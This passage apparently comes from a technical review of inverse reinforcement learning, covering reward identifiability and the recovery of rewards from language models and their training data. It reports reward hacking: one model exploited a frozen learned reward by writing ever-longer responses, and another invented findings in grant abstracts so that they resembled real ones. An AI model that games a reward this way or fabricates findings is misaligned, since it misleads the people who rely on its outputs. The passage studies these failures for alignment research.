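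The café and the restaurant show how both can be true. If we judge the impatient person by a discount factor of 0.9 and include the entropy bonus, as transfer theory does, their choices fall only 0.08 short of the best possible. If the restaurant is then moved next to the café, one step away, a soft-optimal agent with the inferred reward picks the restaurant 48% of the time instead of 71%, and loses only 0.12. This loss is comparable to the person's own shortfall, even though the inferred reward ranks the two places the wrong way round.

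Skalse and Abate's distance depends only on the ranking, so a reversal counts as serious even when it has little effect. This is the right approach if a more capable agent will optimise the reward, because an agent with no randomness would always choose the café and get 0.9 when it could have had 1.8.

The two approaches also allow different rewards. The transfer results limit the size of the rewards, which excludes the 90 and −97.98 in the table above. They also use several environments to remove shaping that is undetectable in a single one, and Skalse and Abate's examples rely on that kind of shaping.

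A proportional error can still be large, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee contains enormous constants even when the expert is perfect, and a strongly biased person may be far from optimal. The milder result is most useful for a skilled expert whose occasional mistakes have minor consequences, such as a professional operating a robot.

### When is a recovered reward a preference?

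Predicting a person's choices well does not by itself show that we have found their preferences, because the opposite reward would predict the same choices if paired with a planner that favours low reward. For example, the forecasts of taxi routes supported a reward only if we assume that drivers mostly choose routes they like.

We can't check the reward directly either. Chan and colleagues point out that if we asked people to state their rewards, we would need to know which biases affect their answers, so they used simulated people instead.

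The word "preference" is easier to justify if we have separate evidence about which of a person's actions are mistakes. If the Lunar Lander players land on the pad once they have practised or seen how gravity works, we have good reason to treat their earlier crashes as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out, in discussing economists who infer preferences from choices, that failing to achieve a goal doesn't mean someone wanted to fail. But this test assumes that practice reveals what people wanted and doesn't change it. That is plausible for a game, but less so for someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement.

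Sometimes there may be no stable preference to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An IRL algorithm would still return a reward, but that reward would depend on how the experimenter framed the choice.

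Someone who plans to act on another person's behalf would do better to treat a recovered reward as a hypothesis and check it with that person before optimising it.

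## What have these methods recovered from language models and their data?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". Each step appends the chosen token, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and the only missing part of the MDP is the reward.

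Appending works the same way for every prompt and every model, so there is no equivalent of moving a wall or disabling a robot's legs. (If the model talks with a user or runs other programs, their replies also enter the text, but the experiments below score single responses.)

Fixed dynamics also make potential shaping less of a problem. Without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every complete response to a given prompt. So if we knew how often a soft-optimal expert gave each response, we would know how much more one response was worth than another, but not how to divide that value among the tokens. A state-only reward doesn't settle this, because a text can only be reached from the text that is one token shorter. Two texts are linked, in the sense that AIRL's recovery theorem requires, only if they are identical except for the last token, so text generation is not decomposable.

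In practice, we see only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the main question is whether a learned reward still works for new prompts, for other models, and for responses from a model trained to score highly on it. The last case is especially demanding because training will push the model towards responses that the reward overrates.

### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, is plain imitation. It raises the probability of each token the expert wrote. The model trains only on the expert's text, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes.

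Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with GAIL and with IQLearn, a method that learns soft values instead of a separate reward. For each token a that the expert wrote after text s, their version of IQLearn minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ(log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is ordinary SFT. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the policy π and the soft values V, as in Cao and colleagues' formula at temperature 1. The method is therefore SFT plus a λ-weighted penalty on large implied rewards. It belongs to the maximum-causal-entropy family, has no discriminator, and can learn from recordings alone.

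These 2024 experiments tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQLearn usually did slightly better than SFT and produced more varied responses. GAIL worked on one family of models only when it started from an SFT model, and was very hard to stabilise on the other family. Also training IQLearn on the model's own text barely improved its accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model cannot take back a wrong token, so it has less to learn about recovering from mistakes than a robot does.

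They also checked whether the learned reward ranked responses as each task's usual measure of quality did. The rank correlation was up to 0.65 for summarisation, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, against roughly zero for rewards calculated from SFT models. These tests used the same tasks as training, and nobody trained a new model on the rewards. The correlations may also overstate how well the rewards judge responses. Without discounting, a response's total implied reward is its log-probability plus the soft value of the prompt (if the value after the end is zero). For any one prompt, the reward then ranks responses exactly as the model's own probabilities do, so part of the correlation may come from distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones.

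The 2026 review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* states that plain imitation usually generalises less well than IRL, and cites a result that imitation's error bound grows with the square of the number of steps. That result concerns mistakes that build up within a response, so it doesn't show that a learned reward will be right about unfamiliar prompts.

### What happens when a model optimises the reward

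Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) directly test optimisation pressure in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers covering its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses, and the logarithm of its output is the reward. This follows GAIL rather than AIRL, because the classifier does not include the policy's probabilities.

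The demonstrations were 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Wiliński and colleagues used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model, and a different language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model. The table leaves out ties.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED with an updated reward | 85.8% |
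| SFT, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PARED with a frozen reward that ignores length | 83.7% |

When the reward stayed frozen, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The classifier had learned to treat longer responses as more typical of the expert, and the model increased its reward by writing longer ones. By the end, the reward scored a demonstration above one of the model's responses only about 8% of the time. Updating the classifier during training kept responses at around 648 tokens, because length no longer reliably distinguished the expert's responses from the model's.

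The updates fixed the policy by changing the reward whenever the model began to exploit it, which is a poor sign for learning a reward once and reusing it. However, removing length from the features worked almost as well, so a frozen reward can still work under optimisation if someone finds and removes the feature that the model would exploit.

PARED also improved on SFT with a second family of models, winning 61.8% of comparisons, compared with 50.1% for SFT. But maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings won 75.9%. This experiment fitted the reward again for the new model, so it tests whether the method, rather than the fitted reward, carries over.

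Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to learn from pairs of better and worse responses. Here each pair consisted of a demonstration and one of the model's own responses, and no person had compared them, so the result doesn't show whether IRL is better or worse than learning from human comparisons.

### Inferring what a model was trained to do

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. An auditor who has the finished language model but not the reward model might try to recover the reward with IRL.

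In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward from two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then searched for a reward that scored each trained model's responses above the original model's by a margin, a method that is neither maximum-entropy IRL nor AIRL.

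They report that the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. However, in their error analysis, the smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic test sentences and correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic ones. The test set had equal numbers of each, so its accuracy would be only about 75%.

Retraining the original models on the recovered rewards gives better evidence because it included a test on a separate collection of prompts. The smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward. For the larger model, the true reward reduced the rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little effect to reproduce.

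An auditor would face a harder problem than Joselowitz and colleagues, who knew that the goal was to reduce toxicity. They paired non-toxic responses with toxic ones, which makes the task much like training a toxicity classifier. They also found several rewards that classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. The true reward was a single classifier, so this variety came from the method and the data, although they regard it as a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences.

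Two later papers from the same group address the ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports better results than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of task. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. It treats a whole response as one action, so it doesn't have to divide the reward among tokens. If the plausible rewards score a response differently, the method can flag the prompt as unfamiliar. Retraining on the average reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

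Their main measure of progress is the volume of the distribution, which shrinks as data arrive. Better estimates of some features can shrink it a lot even if the data contain no information about others. A small volume is therefore weak evidence that the reward will generalise to cases where those other features matter.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start explicitly from maximum-entropy IRL. If RLHF has found the best policy for a reward R and a penalty of strength β, then for a response y to a prompt x,

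R(x, y) = β log(π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt,

where π_E is the trained model and π₀ the original. Suppose the original model gives a polite answer 10% of the time and a blunt one 90% of the time, and training changes this to 40% and 60%. With β at 1, the polite answer is worth log 6 ≈ 1.79 more than the blunt one. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which ignores the starting point, would conclude that training favoured bluntness, because the model is still blunt more often than not.

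Beigi and colleagues learn R from samples by training a network to pick out one response by the trained model from among several by the original model. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered reward and the true reward. They also trained new policies on the recovered reward, and these won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the RLHF model. This is a stronger test than correlation, because the policies were optimised for the recovered reward.

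The method aims only to find a reward that explains how training changed the model, and other rewards could explain the same behaviour. If RLHF stopped early, the formula would describe that change rather than the reward model used in training. The method can also identify features that the model exploits to get high scores without giving good answers. Its reported precision is above 90%, but it first needs some known examples of each kind of exploitation.

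### Rewards for reasoning

Language models can learn to work through a problem before answering if a program checks their final answers and rewards the correct ones. Many tasks have no such program, so several recent methods learn a reward from expert solutions. The three methods below are adversarial but, like PARED, are not strictly AIRL.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) start from maximum likelihood and derive a gradient with the same form as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that a penalty for departing from a reference model replaces the entropy bonus. The algorithm they use, RARO, is less direct. A critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. They found that a critic that judged one answer at a time became uninformative as the policy improved, the same weakness that leaves GAIL without a useful reward.

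Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, nevertheless made single-answer judging work, with a separate and often much larger language model as the judge. Their method, RAL, rewards each answer with the judge's estimate of the probability that it came from the reference set. The judge receives the answer without the reasoning. The table shows each method's scores on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

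| Task | SFT | Adversarial reward | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles (RARO) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (RARO, largest model) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication (RAL) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Number puzzles in code (RAL) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas (RAL) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The adversarial reward's advantage over SFT was clearest on multiplication. SFT on bare answers taught the model almost nothing, while the adversarial reward let it discover useful steps that were not in the data. RAL's small leads over the answer checker on multiplication and code are within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer. SFT was the best method on chemical formulas.

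Cai and colleagues also tried DPO, again pairing expert answers with the model's own. It scored 40.4% on the number puzzles and 36.9% on general mathematics, below RARO on both.

These scores measure a policy that trained alongside its critic, so they do not show how well a new model could learn from the finished critic. Cai and colleagues reused their critic to choose among 16 attempts at each mathematics problem in a knockout tournament, which raised their smallest model's score from 41.3% to 53.6%. However, the problems still came from the same dataset.

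Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further and tested rewards on other datasets and another model. Their method, R-AIRL, takes its name and formula for the policy's signal from AIRL, but it labels the data differently. It treats expert solutions as good, along with any of the learner's own solutions that reach the expert's answer. It treats solutions with a different answer as bad, along with expert solutions that contain deliberately inserted errors. On questions with one correct answer, labelling the learner's solutions this way amounts to checking their answers, which may explain part of the method's advantage over SFT.

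R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of its three versions in each case. The versions differ in how often they score the reasoning, which greatly affects the results. On school mathematics, one model reached 85.8% with a single score at the end and 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% for SFT.

In the transfer test, Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with two other models to choose the best of 16 solutions from an SFT model. All 18 combinations beat a random choice, including 12 in which the reward came from a different dataset. In four of those 12, the gain is identical to that of a reward learned on the target dataset, which suggests a mistake in the table. The other eight gains range from 3.0 to 10.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rewards capture something about sound reasoning beyond a single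 dataset. But choosing among 16 solutions optimises against the reward far less than training does, and every dataset had definite answers.

Open-ended writing shows more clearly what an adversarial reward measures. Albert Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. When biomedical scientists were shown a real abstract beside one of the model's, they mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. For three leading commercial models, the rate was 21% to 37%. The model's later abstracts included more coherent arguments and hypotheses based on preliminary findings, but it had no findings, so it had to invent them. The judge rewarded abstracts for resembling real ones, and a reward learned this way cannot distinguish a true finding from an equally convincing false one.
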